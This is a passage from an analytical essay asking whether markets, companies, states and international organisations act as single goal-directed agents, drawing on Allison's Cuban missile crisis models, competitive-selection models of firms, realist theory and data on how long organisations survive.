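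An example adapted from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* shows how much this can matter. Alice values her possessions at peppers × peppers × mushrooms, and Bob values his at peppers × mushrooms × mushrooms. The market price is three peppers for a mushroom, and an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

Suppose first that Alice owns nearly everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. She accepts, because her score rises by an eighth. If instead Bob owns nearly everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses, because his score would fall by a quarter. The price is the same in both cases, so it can't tell the outsider what "the market" will agree to. (The dialogue's own figures contain a slip in the algebra, which is why these differ.)

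Soares thought Wentworth had given up too soon, because sensible traders would find a way around their vetoes. In a move from S2 to S3, the first trader loses 1 and the second gains 2. If the numbers are amounts of money, the second trader can pay the first 1.5, leaving them with 7.5 and 4.5, which both prefer to the 7 and 4 they had in S2. Traders who can pay each other freely will always choose the state with the largest total. The totals for S1, S2 and S3 are 10, 11 and 12, so the pair has a single ranking.

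Wentworth changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* explains how the traders could manage without payments. Before they know which offers will come up, the first trader promises not to block moves from S2 to S3, and the second promises not to block moves from S1 to S2. If the two kinds of move happen equally often, the traders spend as much time in S2 as before, but less in S1 and more in S3. For every pair of moves, each trader loses 1 on the move they promised not to block and gains 2 on the other. If one kind of move would come up more often, the traders can use a lottery to set how often each promise applies.

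In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument considers only traders who ignore what might come next and turn down any offer that one of them ranks below what they have now. He thinks the traders could follow other rules that stop them from wasting opportunities and still not have a single ranking.

In real markets, the difficulty of making contracts seems to matter more than the choice of rule. Two traders could easily agree to give up their vetoes, but nobody can sign such an agreement for everyone who buys or sells wheat. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that the bargaining could break down, and that traders who expect different offers might not find terms that suit them all. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at collecting a guaranteed gain than at avoiding exploitation.

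A company looks rather like the contract that the wheat traders can't sign. Its employees and shareholders give up their veto over most decisions in return for wages and dividends, and they gain from acting together. This suggests that whether a group has one set of goals depends on how easily its members can make binding agreements. AI systems that could make reliable promises to one another might therefore combine into a single agent more easily than people do, and Soares expects very capable ones not to pass up gains that require no sacrifice.

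### The missiles in Cuba

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. The political scientist Graham Allison used this decision to question whether a state is a single actor. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) sets out three ways of explaining the blockade.

Model I treats the nation as one rational decision-maker with "the equivalent of a single utility function". It gives a good explanation of the US blockade using only one goal, which was to get the missiles removed without a nuclear war. President Kennedy's advisers also considered doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion and an air strike. A blockade was firmer than a protest, but it let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, avoid a fight by keeping his ships away.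 Any fight would be at sea and close to home, where the US Navy was strongest.

In Model II, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, each of which mostly does what it has practised. Leaders can choose only from what these organisations are ready to do. For instance, an air strike on Cuba became less attractive when the Air Force said it couldn't guarantee to destroy every missile. It would have needed at least 500 sorties to be sure of preventing retaliation.

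Allison's most striking example of routine is Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the Pacific Fleet had received a war warning and learned that Japanese embassies were destroying their codes. A single rational actor would have sent the ships out of harbour and put patrols in the air. Instead, the Navy did almost exactly what it had done on the previous two days.

In Model III, policy results from bargaining between officials who want different things. Allison compares this to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. We would naturally assume that one person was playing each side. But if Black gave up a knight for nothing, and the only effect was to make the black rook the king's main guard, we might suspect that several people were sharing the pieces and that one of them cared more about the rook's position than about winning.

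Some of Allison's examples are weaker evidence than others against the idea that a state has one set of goals. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticise him for not separating the number of actors from the question of whether their goals conflict. People who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate if each sees only part of the situation. Presumably everyone at Pearl Harbor wanted the fleet to survive, so the disaster is evidence that the Navy was slow to act on a shared goal.

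The Air Force's reaction to Kennedy's first budget is better evidence of divided goals. The Air Force protested loudly when the budget gave it about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of total military spending. Allison thinks it protested because it was determined not to lose its share to the other services. If so, part of the American state was seeking power at the expense of other parts, which is different from the state seeking power as a whole.

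Bendor and Hammond also think Model I deserves a fairer test. A single rational actor may be badly informed about its rivals, which would explain many decisions that seem irrational. They argue that some of Model II's claims are illogical and that Model II is hard to distinguish from Model III. Allison later turned the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* and concluded that the book still didn't explain the crisis.

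Even so, Allison's models are a problem for List's argument that we can't explain states without treating them as agents. In the missile crisis, a shared goal explains fairly well why Kennedy's group preferred the blockade to the other options. It doesn't explain why those were the options, or how sailors and pilots carried out their orders. Allison chose the crisis partly because it suited Model I so well. A few people made the decision in secret, with the country's survival at stake. A state that behaves like one agent under those conditions might not do so when it sets farm subsidies.

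### Tests from AI research

Researchers who worry about AI systems with goals have tried to define precisely when a system has a goal, and their tests also apply to organisations. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects on the world.

This excludes the thermostat, which met the textbook definition that Kuipers used. If we rewire a house so that the boiler cools it, the thermostat will still turn the boiler on whenever the house is cold. An electrician would notice and fix the wiring, so the thermostat and the electrician together might pass. Companies raise the same question about what to count as part of the system. A billing department may follow a pointless rule for years, but the company as a whole adapts if its managers notice and change the rule.

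We can apply Kenton and colleagues' test to the claim that the wheat market "aims" to keep people supplied with bread. Normally, a shortage raises the price and farmers respond by growing more. Suppose instead that high prices made them grow less. If the market aimed at plentiful bread, the price should stay low during a shortage. But hungry buyers would still outbid one another, and the price would rise as before. Each trader is an agent and would look for a new way to make money, but nobody would adjust the price to protect the supply. The test therefore distinguishes agents from arrangements that merely have useful results.

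It gives a yes or a no, which is awkward for bodies that sometimes act together and sometimes don't. MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) treats the matter as one of degree, and asks how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. In the simplest case, the system makes a series of equally important yes-or-no choices, and the goal predicts a proportion p of them correctly, where p is at least a half. The score is then

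1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The score is 0 if the goal predicts decisions no better than a coin toss, and it approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Suppose a company has had 100 chances to buy a rival. If the goal of gaining power correctly predicts 60 of its decisions, that goal scores about 0.03, while a profit goal that predicts 90 scores about 0.53. The measure can therefore compare two explanations of the same behaviour, a comparison usually missing from the argument about power-seeking organisations.

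We still have to name the goals beforehand, because afterwards we could find a goal to fit any record. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. The score does depend on which choices and outcomes the researcher counts. But two researchers who disagree about whether the goal is power or profit could agree in advance on a list of decisions, and they could then learn something by comparing the scores, even if neither score meant much alone.

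Nobody seems to have run these tests properly on organisations, so the answers below are guesses from the evidence so far.

| | Who can settle on one view? | If its actions had the opposite effect, would it change them? | How well would one goal predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat market | Nobody | Traders would, to protect their own profits, but nobody would for the market | Badly for the market, well for each trader |
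| Company | The board, unless the owners revolt | Usually: a board would stop paying for lobbying that made the rules stricter | Often well for profit; power needs its own evidence |
| State | The government, though departments may resist | Quickly where leaders are paying attention, slowly where routine governs | Well in some crises, worse for ordinary budgets |
| International organisation | Senior staff, within limits that governments set | Only if staff notice and their own rules let them respond | Moderately for its official mission |

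The company's row would look worse for a firm whose managers were merely lazy, as Yudkowsky suspects some are. We could ask whether the International Monetary Fund would stop recommending budget cuts if the cuts worsened a country's shortage of foreign currency. If its economists kept recommending them, their professional habits would predict the Fund's behaviour better than its mission.

### What would settle it

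The most useful cases are those where an organisation's members want one thing and its procedure implies another. Suppose the board in the takeover example decides by voting on reasons, and so fights off the bid. A year later, after two of the directors have retired and been replaced, a similar bid arrives. A researcher could ask the new directors privately what they think before the board meets. If the board's earlier commitments predict its decision better than the directors' own opinions do, and this happens at many companies, companies have views that outlast the people who formed them. If the new directors do what they privately wanted, we can explain the decision without a group agent.

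A sudden change in the law could provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose a government starts penalising companies for growing by acquisition, so that each purchase reduces profits. In a company with one set of goals, the finance department, the lawyers and the sales team should all adjust their plans at about the same time. If the deal-makers keep buying companies because their bonuses still depend on the number of deals, the company has several sets of goals, and the bonus scheme determines which one it acts on.

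In markets, a researcher could look for gains that everyone would accept but nobody has collected, like the move from S2 to S3 with a payment attached. *Why Not Subagents?* challenges economists by arguing that if markets really don't act as one agent, somebody should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts. If traders ignored such an offer even when it was cheap and easy to understand, that would be good evidence for Wentworth's earlier view that markets don't act as one agent.

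How much an organisation acts like a single agent could vary as much between decisions as between organisations. The American government might look like one agent during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but like the Army, the Navy and the Air Force competing for money when it drew up the next defence budget.

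## Does competition reward power, profit or caution?

Competition can shape an organisation even if its departments want different things. Friedman expected the companies that survive competition to be those that maximise profit, while Mearsheimer expected states to want all the power they could get. Economists have since built models in which companies fail or shrink relative to their rivals. In these models, the type of company that survives depends on details such as how much cash the owners take out and whether the rivals all sell to the same customers.

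### Why paying dividends can be fatal

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied a company whose earnings rise and fall at random. The owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep, and the company fails as soon as its money runs out. They define profit as what the company is expected to pay out over its life, with later payments counting for less. If profit meant earnings instead, the best policy would be never to pay anything out.

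A company that maximises profit in this sense is certain to fail eventually. Each pound it keeps protects it against bad luck, but an extra pound adds less protection as the reserve grows. Once the reserve is large enough, another pound is worth more to the investors than to the company, so the company pays out everything above that level. The reserve therefore never rises above a fixed ceiling, and given unlimited time, a run of losses long enough to exhaust it will occur.

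A company that keeps more of its earnings may escape, because its reserve can grow until ordinary losses no longer threaten it. In the simplest case, the company starts with a reserve y, earns m a year on average and pays out a smaller amount w every year. If s is the variance of its yearly earnings, its chance of surviving for ever is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

Suppose a company has £10 million and earns £1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £5 million (so the variance, s, is 25). If it keeps all its earnings, its chance of surviving for ever is 1 − exp(−2 × 1 × 10/25), or about 55 per cent. If it pays out £500,000 a year, the chance falls to 33 per cent. If it pays out all capital above a fixed ceiling, the chance is zero, however high the ceiling.

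A company with zero chance of surviving forever might still last for centuries. If investors discount future payments at 5 per cent a year, Dutta and Radner's equations give a profit-maximising ceiling of about £16 million for this company, and it lasts about 15 years on average. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the ceiling rises to about £47 million and the average life to about 280 years. The company maximises profit in both cases, so the difference comes from how patient its owners are.

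Caution also affects which projects a company chooses. Suppose the same company could switch to a business that earns £2 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million. If it keeps all its earnings, switching would double its average income but cut its chance of surviving for ever from 55 to 33 per cent. Dutta and Radner show that a profit-maximiser close to bankruptcy is as careful as a company that cares only about survival. It takes more risk as its reserve grows, and when the reserve reaches its ceiling, it chooses the project that earns the most on average.

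A company that hoards cash can still attract investors if it is productive enough. If its project could return £1.50 for every pound invested, in today's money, and investors can get only £1.20 elsewhere, the owner can promise them £1.20 and keep the rest as a cushion. Dutta and Radner think this is realistic because some companies are more productive than others. In their analysis, investors insist on profit-maximisers only if anyone can copy the most productive company instantly and without limit. They accept that the threat of a takeover might also discourage hoarding.

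They conclude that eventually practically none of the surviving companies will be maximising profit, though this could take a very long time. Suppose 100 profit-maximising companies start each year and last 15 years on average, so that about 1,500 exist at any time. If just one cautious company a year turns out to be immortal, the immortal companies will take 1,500 years to reach the same number.

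Their result is also about the number of companies, not their wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which most companies end up cautious, but the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. Wealth seems more important than numbers for a question about power.

Caution and power are hard to separate here. A company that saves its earnings to survive losses also gains power, because it could use the reserve to buy rivals or fund politicians. But if it spends the reserve on a risky takeover, it is no longer protected against those losses. Competition of this kind therefore favors companies that hold resources without gambling them.

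### When profit does win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reach a result much closer to Friedman's. In their main model, companies that get the highest return on their money drive out those that don't. The model has no bad luck, since everyone foresees future prices. Companies can't borrow or sell shares, so they grow only by reinvesting what they earn. A company that doubles its inputs also doubles its output, so it never reaches a size at which more money is useless. (Dutta and Radner assume that it does.)

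The two papers also define profit-maximising differently. Blume and Easley's profit-maximiser gets the most revenue it can from the money already in the company, and the owner decides separately how much to take out. Dutta and Radner's profit-maximiser fails because of how much it takes out. A company could therefore maximise profit in one sense but not the other, and the results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest.

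Patience matters in Blume and Easley's model too. Suppose an efficient company turns £100 into £110 and its owner reinvests 90 per cent, leaving £99 in the business. A less efficient company turns £100 into £106, but its owner reinvests 95 per cent, leaving £100.70. If this continues, the less efficient company will take over. The proof that profit-maximisers win therefore holds only if owners are equally patient.

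Even then, the most efficient way of producing something can disappear. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four companies use the same raw material to make two goods, which we can call nuts and bolts. One unit of material gives:

| Company | Bolts | Nuts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If A gets 30 per cent of the material and B gets 70 per cent, together they make 0.335 bolts and 0.73 nuts per unit of material, which is more of both than D can make. With a different split, they make more of both than C can. But if customers need nuts and bolts in nearly fixed proportions, only C and D survive. Whenever A has too much money, it makes too many bolts, the price of bolts collapses, and A makes a loss. B then has too much money, and the same thing happens with nuts.

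Swings like these are costly because returns compound. A company that loses half its capital one year and gains 80 per cent the next ends up with only 90 per cent of what it started with. This probably explains why the specialists do badly, and it is another way competition can reward steadiness over efficiency.

Blume and Easley point out that if A and B merged, the combined company would drive out C and D, because one owner would decide how much of each good to make. So competition can favour a merger even if nobody wants to be bigger for its own sake.

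Friedman's argument still fails when companies can raise money from investors. If all investors judge companies correctly, they never fund a bad one, so competition has no bad companies to eliminate. If some investors misjudge companies, they can get richer and keep funding bad ones, as examples from Blume and Easley show.

### Hurting a rival more than yourself

Both models mostly concern how well a company does for itself. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considered companies large enough to affect one another's profits. Such a company can improve its chances relative to its rivals by giving up some profit, if this costs the rivals even more. Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful".

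Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs £1 per unit to make. The price starts at £13 and falls by £1 for every thousand units they make between them. If each company makes 4,000 units, the price is £5 and each earns a profit of £16,000. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. But if one raises its output to 6,000, the price falls to £3, and that company earns £12,000 while its rival earns £8,000. If companies copy whichever one earns more, the rival will also make 6,000, the price will fall to £1, and neither will make a profit.

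Whether spite spreads depends on whom companies compare themselves with. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, added companies that sell in separate markets and so aren't harmed. In the example, a company in another market still earns £16,000 and has little reason to copy one that earns £12,000. If there are N companies altogether, with n in each market, the stable profit margin as a share of the price is

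(N − n)/(εn(N − 1))

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to the price. With two companies in each market and ε equal to 2, the margin is zero if there is only one market, about 17 per cent if there are two, and about 24 per cent if there are ten. Ordinary profit-seeking would give 25 per cent, so a few outside examples remove most of the spite.

Ireland also asked whether anyone would copy a company that was losing money. A company that loses 1 while its direct rival loses 10 has beaten the rival, but a company elsewhere earning 2 would be foolish to copy it. If companies copy only those that at least break even, spite stops when profits reach zero.

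Spite needn't involve malice. Ireland discusses a model by Vickers in which shareholders hire managers who care about market share as well as profit. An aggressive manager makes rivals produce less, so each company has a reason to hire one, and they all end up producing more than they would if their managers cared only about profit. Ireland found that companies with even more aggressive managers could usually then spread, except where companies in other markets greatly outnumbered the direct rivals.

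Of the company models, Schaffer's comes closest to rewarding power at other people's expense. But when every company is spiteful, customers get a low price and the companies make no profit. Hurting a rival would bring lasting power only if the rival went bankrupt and nobody replaced it. In the example, the remaining company could then keep making 6,000 units and earn £36,000. A government that blocked new entrants would make spite much more rewarding.

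*An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, describes Verner's idea that animals may come to hold more territory than would otherwise be best for them because it keeps others away from scarce resources. A company that buys patents it never uses may be doing the same, though it may also just be keeping its options open.

Competition can also reward cooperation. *Axelrod Meets Cournot* describes a rule under which a company imitates its competitor. The company never does worse than the competitor, and two companies that both follow the rule earn the highest joint profit. If enough companies start with this rule, it tends to take over. In the example above, two such companies would make 3,000 units each and earn £18,000, more than spiteful or ordinary rivals earn. Customers would pay £7.

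### How fast can selection work?

Even where competition does favour a trait, it may take too long to matter. Suppose 1 per cent of companies have some trait that makes them grow by 5 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 3 per cent. To reach half the total, the companies with the trait have to go from 1 for every 99 others to 1 for every 1, so the number of years needed is

ln 99/ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 239

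In most markets, laws, technology and customers will all change within 239 years, and the trait might stop being an advantage. Organisations can also copy one another, as European armies copied Prussia's, and copying can spread a trait much faster than differences in growth do.

A type of AI system that doubled every year while the others grew by 3 per cent would need only about 7 years to go from 1 per cent of all systems to half. By then there would be about 120 times as many copies of it, and they would all need hardware to run on. The rise is this fast only because the others grow slowly. If they grew by 90 per cent a year, it would take about 90 years.

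AI systems could also go through more rounds of copying in a year. If developers replaced their systems every week, and a trait had the same small advantage in each round as the companies had in a year, 239 rounds would take less than five years. So selection too weak to explain how companies behave might still shape AI systems.

These sums assume that copies keep the trait. The reference article *Evolutionary game theory* says the standard equations for this kind of process also assume that strategies "breed true". If 2 per cent of the companies with the trait lose it each year, their growth falls from 5 per cent to 2.9 per cent, below the others' 3 per cent, and the trait never spreads. If the AI systems with the trait double every year while the others grow by 3 per cent, nearly half the copies would have to lose the trait each year to stop it from spreading.

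Companies probably lose traits at something like 2 per cent a year, because founders retire and new managers have their own ideas. An exact copy of an AI system loses none, but developers also retrain these systems, which can remove a trait or add a new one. A trait might therefore be very stable across a million copies of one version and disappear in the next. We also can't work out from the arithmetic what the trait will be.

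Easy copying might also make caution less valuable. Dutta and Radner found that investors can insist on maximum profit when anyone can immediately copy the best company. A business run almost entirely by software would be easier to copy than a car maker. If it went bankrupt, somebody could start another copy the next day, so its owners would have little reason to pay for a large reserve.

### Does expansion make a state safer?

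A state can't start another copy of itself after losing a war, so caution ought to matter more to states. Mearsheimer takes this as a reason to gather as much power as possible, while defensive realists reply that too much power can unite a state's neighbours against it. Waltz, one of the defensive realists, thought sensible leaders want "an appropriate amount" of power, because weakness can also invite an attack.

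Conquest can make a state stronger but less safe, because it gives other states more reason to unite against it. Suppose there are five states with 20 units of strength each, and one conquers a neighbour. It now has 40 units against a possible coalition of 60, where before it had 20 against 80. Say that a coalition of all the others would defeat it nine times in ten before the conquest and six times in ten afterwards. If the chance of such a coalition was 10 per cent before the conquest, the risk of defeat was 9 per cent. The conquest has made the state safer only if the chance of a coalition is now below 15 per cent.

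The dispute is therefore largely about how often threatened states unite in time. Mearsheimer (2009) argues in *Reckless States and Realism* that they often don't. Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1870 and turned itself into Germany without meeting an effective coalition. In the 1930s, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to stop Hitler early. A coalition eventually defeated him, but Mearsheimer thinks he came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war in autumn 1941.

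Mearsheimer also cites three cases, from Stephen Van Evera, in which one state came to dominate its region: Rome, the Qin dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany tried and failed. We can't estimate a success rate from seven famous cases. The failures may also be easier to notice, because a success ends the rivalry and leaves no balance of power to study.

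The number of great powers could also matter. Waltz argues that when there are several, it is unclear who should deal with a threat, and an ambitious leader can hope that the others won't unite. When there are only two, he says, each reacts quickly to the other. They may overreact, but he thinks this is less dangerous than failing to react. If he is right, expansion should be less rewarding with two great powers than with five.

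Waltz doesn't assume that states are rational, and relies on the international system to punish those that behave foolishly. Mearsheimer also objects that if foolish states are common, a sensible state can't count on deterring its enemies or on its allies' help. It would be safer with much more power of its own, and he thinks it might even have to start a preventive war. He accepts that this would frighten the reckless states and make them even more aggressive.

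This is a good objection to Waltz, but it also weakens the idea that competition has made states good at seeking power. If great powers are still reckless after centuries of being punished for it, the punishment can't be changing them much.

Other defensive realists agree that states often behave badly. Charles Glaser wrote in the 1990s about cooperation as a way for states to help themselves, but Mearsheimer reports that Glaser later described his theory as advice about what states should do, not a prediction of what they will do. Jack Snyder (not the Snyder who reviewed Mearsheimer's book) blames selfish interest groups, which can sell bad ideas more easily where a few groups dominate politics than in a democracy. Taliaferro, in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, argues that states often expand because their leaders mistakenly believe that aggression is the only way to be safe.

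On these accounts, a state can expand repeatedly without being rewarded for it. Its leaders may be wrong about the benefits, or an arms manufacturer may gain from a war that leaves the country weaker. So a long record of expansion can't show that competition selects for it unless we also know how the states that held back fared.

### What each setting rewards

| Setting | What competition rewards | What could change this |
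|---|---|---|
| Companies with risky earnings and limited room to grow | Large reserves and low payouts | Investors who can insist on maximum profit; takeovers |
| Companies that grow by reinvesting, with equally patient owners | The highest return on each pound | Wide swings in prices |
| A few companies with the same customers | Doing better than the others, even at a cost | Successful companies elsewhere to copy; a risk of bankruptcy |
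| States whose neighbours unite quickly | Restraint, with enough arms to deter an attack | Neighbours who hesitate or join the aggressor |
| States whose neighbours don't unite | Expansion | Conquests that cost more than they bring in |
| AI systems that people copy and retrain | Whatever developers and customers choose to keep | Retraining that removes a trait faster than it spreads |

None of these settings rewards an organisation for always choosing the option that gives it the most power, though the case of a state with divided neighbours comes closest. I think the company models are fairly strong evidence against a general rule that competition produces power-maximisers, because small changes in their assumptions lead to very different winners. They don't rule out power-seeking in a particular industry.

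A researcher could test the company models by tracking every company founded in an industry during a period of a few years, including those that failed, and recording each one's payouts, retained earnings and return on capital. If Dutta and Radner's result matters over decades, low payouts should predict survival, especially where earnings are volatile. If Blume and Easley's matters more, return on capital should predict which companies end up with most of the assets.

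The same records could test whether power itself helps companies survive. Some companies spend more on acquisitions and lobbying than the expected profits would justify. If they outlast others that began with similar reserves and returns, competition is rewarding power. If they do no better, they may spend this way because their directors like running large companies.

Comparing great powers that faced a serious threat with those that were safe would help answer this question for states. Mearsheimer mentions Barry Posen's view that serious threats make states behave strategically, while in safer times their armed forces get into trouble by following their own habits. If Posen is right, some of the most reckless expansion should come from states that nobody was threatening, and competition would be a poor explanation for it.

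## How long organisations last and whether they expand when they can

Researchers have already collected some of the records needed for such tests. They know a good deal about how long organisations last but much less about whether they expand when they can, partly because a company that decides against a takeover rarely announces it.

### Companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Half the companies born at the same time are dead after about ten years, whatever their industry.

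Their estimates of this half-life range from 7 to 12 years. The lowest uses only companies that were born and died within the period, so it leaves out the longest-lived ones. The highest includes the survivors and assumes a constant risk of death. That risk is 0.058 per year, which gives a half-life of ln 2/0.058, or about 12 years.

Age makes little difference to a company's chance of survival. One that joined the stock market forty years ago is about as likely to disappear next year as one that joined ten years ago. If companies got better at surviving with practice, or if the cautious companies in Dutta and Radner's model were slowly accumulating, the older ones should be safer. There may be a few such companies, because the curve that best fits the data levels off as if 7 or 8 per cent never died. However, the levelling off partly reflects companies that were still alive when the records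 stopped.

We can't extend these figures to very old companies. At a risk of 0.1 per year, which Daepp and colleagues use for a rough calculation, one company in 22,000 would last 100 years. At 0.058, one in 330 would. Neither rate would produce a company like Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that was reputedly founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006.

"Death" is also a strong word for most of these cases. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. Another 18 per cent of the companies left the stock market or went private, and many of those presumably kept trading. So companies go out of business much more slowly than the half-life suggests.

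A merger ends the target company as a separate organisation, usually with its board's agreement. The buyer expands and the seller gives up its independence, so a merger is evidence that companies seek power, but also evidence against the claim that they seek to persist.

### International organisations

Political scientists used to assume that international organisations almost never die. Barnett and Finnemore, for instance, remarked that these bodies often produce self-defeating results without anyone dismantling them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, checked the assumption by tracing 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them had ended, or 39 per cent. (A later article, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, gives 216 and cites the earlier article for it, but 218 is the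 figure there. It is about two-fifths either way.)

The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20. These figures leave out organisations still running, so they don't give the life expectancy of a new one. Of the 24 organisations that governments founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

Of the organisations that ended, 61 were replaced by successors, 40 merged with another organisation or became part of one, 58 were dissolved by governments, and 48 stopped doing anything. The share that died falls considerably if we don't count replacements and mergers as deaths. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) uses this stricter definition and a slightly different list, and finds that 140 of 534 organisations died, or 26 per cent. Only 10 per cent of major organisations died, compared with 33 per cent of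 minor ones.

Even the stricter definition may overstate how much disappears. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) looked at 26 major organisations that ended and found that other institutions took over at least some of the work or assets of 21. One leading dataset lists the League of Nations as dead, while another lists it as replaced. The United Nations Charter doesn't mention the League, but the League's assets went to the UN, and its palace in Geneva became the UN's second headquarters.

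Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, compared 150 international organisations and found that those with larger staffs were much more likely to survive. With other differences held constant, their estimates imply that an organisation with more than 50 staff faced about a quarter of a smaller one's risk of death over the whole period, and about a ninth after 1945. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Debre and Dijkstra found little sign that flexible treaties helped, though they had expected them to, since governments negotiate escape clauses and amendment procedures to cope with surprises.

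Organisations with more staff may last longer partly because staff sometimes fight to keep their organisation going. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more, and it survived. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and wouldn't close those anyway. Exact staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organisations that had ended. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if nothing they read suggested a sizeable staff, so an obscure organisation that ended long ago could count as small just because nobody wrote much about it.

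Staff can do little to save an organisation if its members leave. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a single departure doesn't raise the risk that an organisation will end, although one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's end. The risk rises when a larger share of the members leave, as happened to the League of Nations, which shrank from 58 members to 23. When the most powerful country in a region leaves, the organisation tends to survive, often because the other members reform it and the country comes back.

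Wars also affect how long organisations last, at least in the larger dataset. Eight organisations ended between 1910 and 1919, about a fifth of those in existence, compared with one in the decade before. Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect of war in their smaller sample, perhaps because they looked at conflicts between particular members rather than upheavals that affected everyone.

### Zombies

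An organisation can also survive while achieving little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations that were supposed to promote trade among their members. She classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which still hold meetings but make little progress towards their goals.

Gray separated living organisations from zombies by estimating how much their members would normally trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. If an organisation was active but its members traded less than this, she counted it as a zombie for that year. For example, if a group of countries would normally trade $10 billion a year but trades only $9 billion, its organisation counts as a zombie, even if the countries would have traded only $7 billion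 without it.

The 38 per cent is a rough figure. Gray's estimates of normal trade come from what countries actually trade, so some groups will always fall below them, however good their organisations are. An organisation that does little for trade may also be active in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade in its first fifteen years, but it moved into security in 1990 and developed what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

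Some zombie organisations recover. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding full meetings in 1994, when Libya refused its turn as president, and did not hold another until 2012. Gray now views stagnation more favourably, arguing in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) that an organisation that keeps meeting preserves its legal authority and institutional memory, so it can adapt when politics changes.

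Zombie organisations, which persist for years with hardly any power, are a problem for the idea that organisations seek power. Staff wanting to keep their jobs is a better explanation for their survival, although even that doesn't always hold. A report on Caricom, the Caribbean trade organisation, found that young professionals stayed at its headquarters in Guyana just long enough to improve their CVs. Caricom persisted even though they weren't fighting for its survival. Its member governments may have found it less trouble to keep it than to close it.

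### Government agencies

National agencies have an even stronger reputation for lasting indefinitely. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman (1976) traced 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. He thought their staff had strong motives to preserve them and worked energetically to do so.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (David Lewis, 2002) found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended, a very different result from Kaufman's. Kaufman had missed every agency that began and ended between his two dates, and he had started with agencies that had already survived until 1923. Lewis also found that an agency is in more danger when its opponents gain power, so a new president with different priorities can defeat even energetic officials.

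### States

Half the countries on a map of the world from 1816 no longer exist, as Fazal points out in *State Death*, but very few have disappeared since 1945. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* defines states more broadly and includes many that the usual lists leave out. It lists 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century as states conquered, absorbed or joined one another. It reached its lowest point in 1912 and has grown quickly since 1945.

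A state can die while its people and most of its officials stay where they are. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. States caught between two rivals are especially likely to die, according to *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004). Each rival might be content to leave the state between them alone if the other did too, but neither can commit to this, and each fears that the other will take it first. This counts against the idea that the weak states in Tilly's Europe were safe because their neighbours preferred to leave them independent.

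The change after 1945 is hard to explain by states' own efforts, because weak states now survive too. Fazal attributes much of it to new norms against conquest. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) extends the analysis to governments that control territory without recognition from other states. A review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo reports that the norm seems to have protected these governments even more than recognised states, which is odd if its main effect was to protect recognised states.

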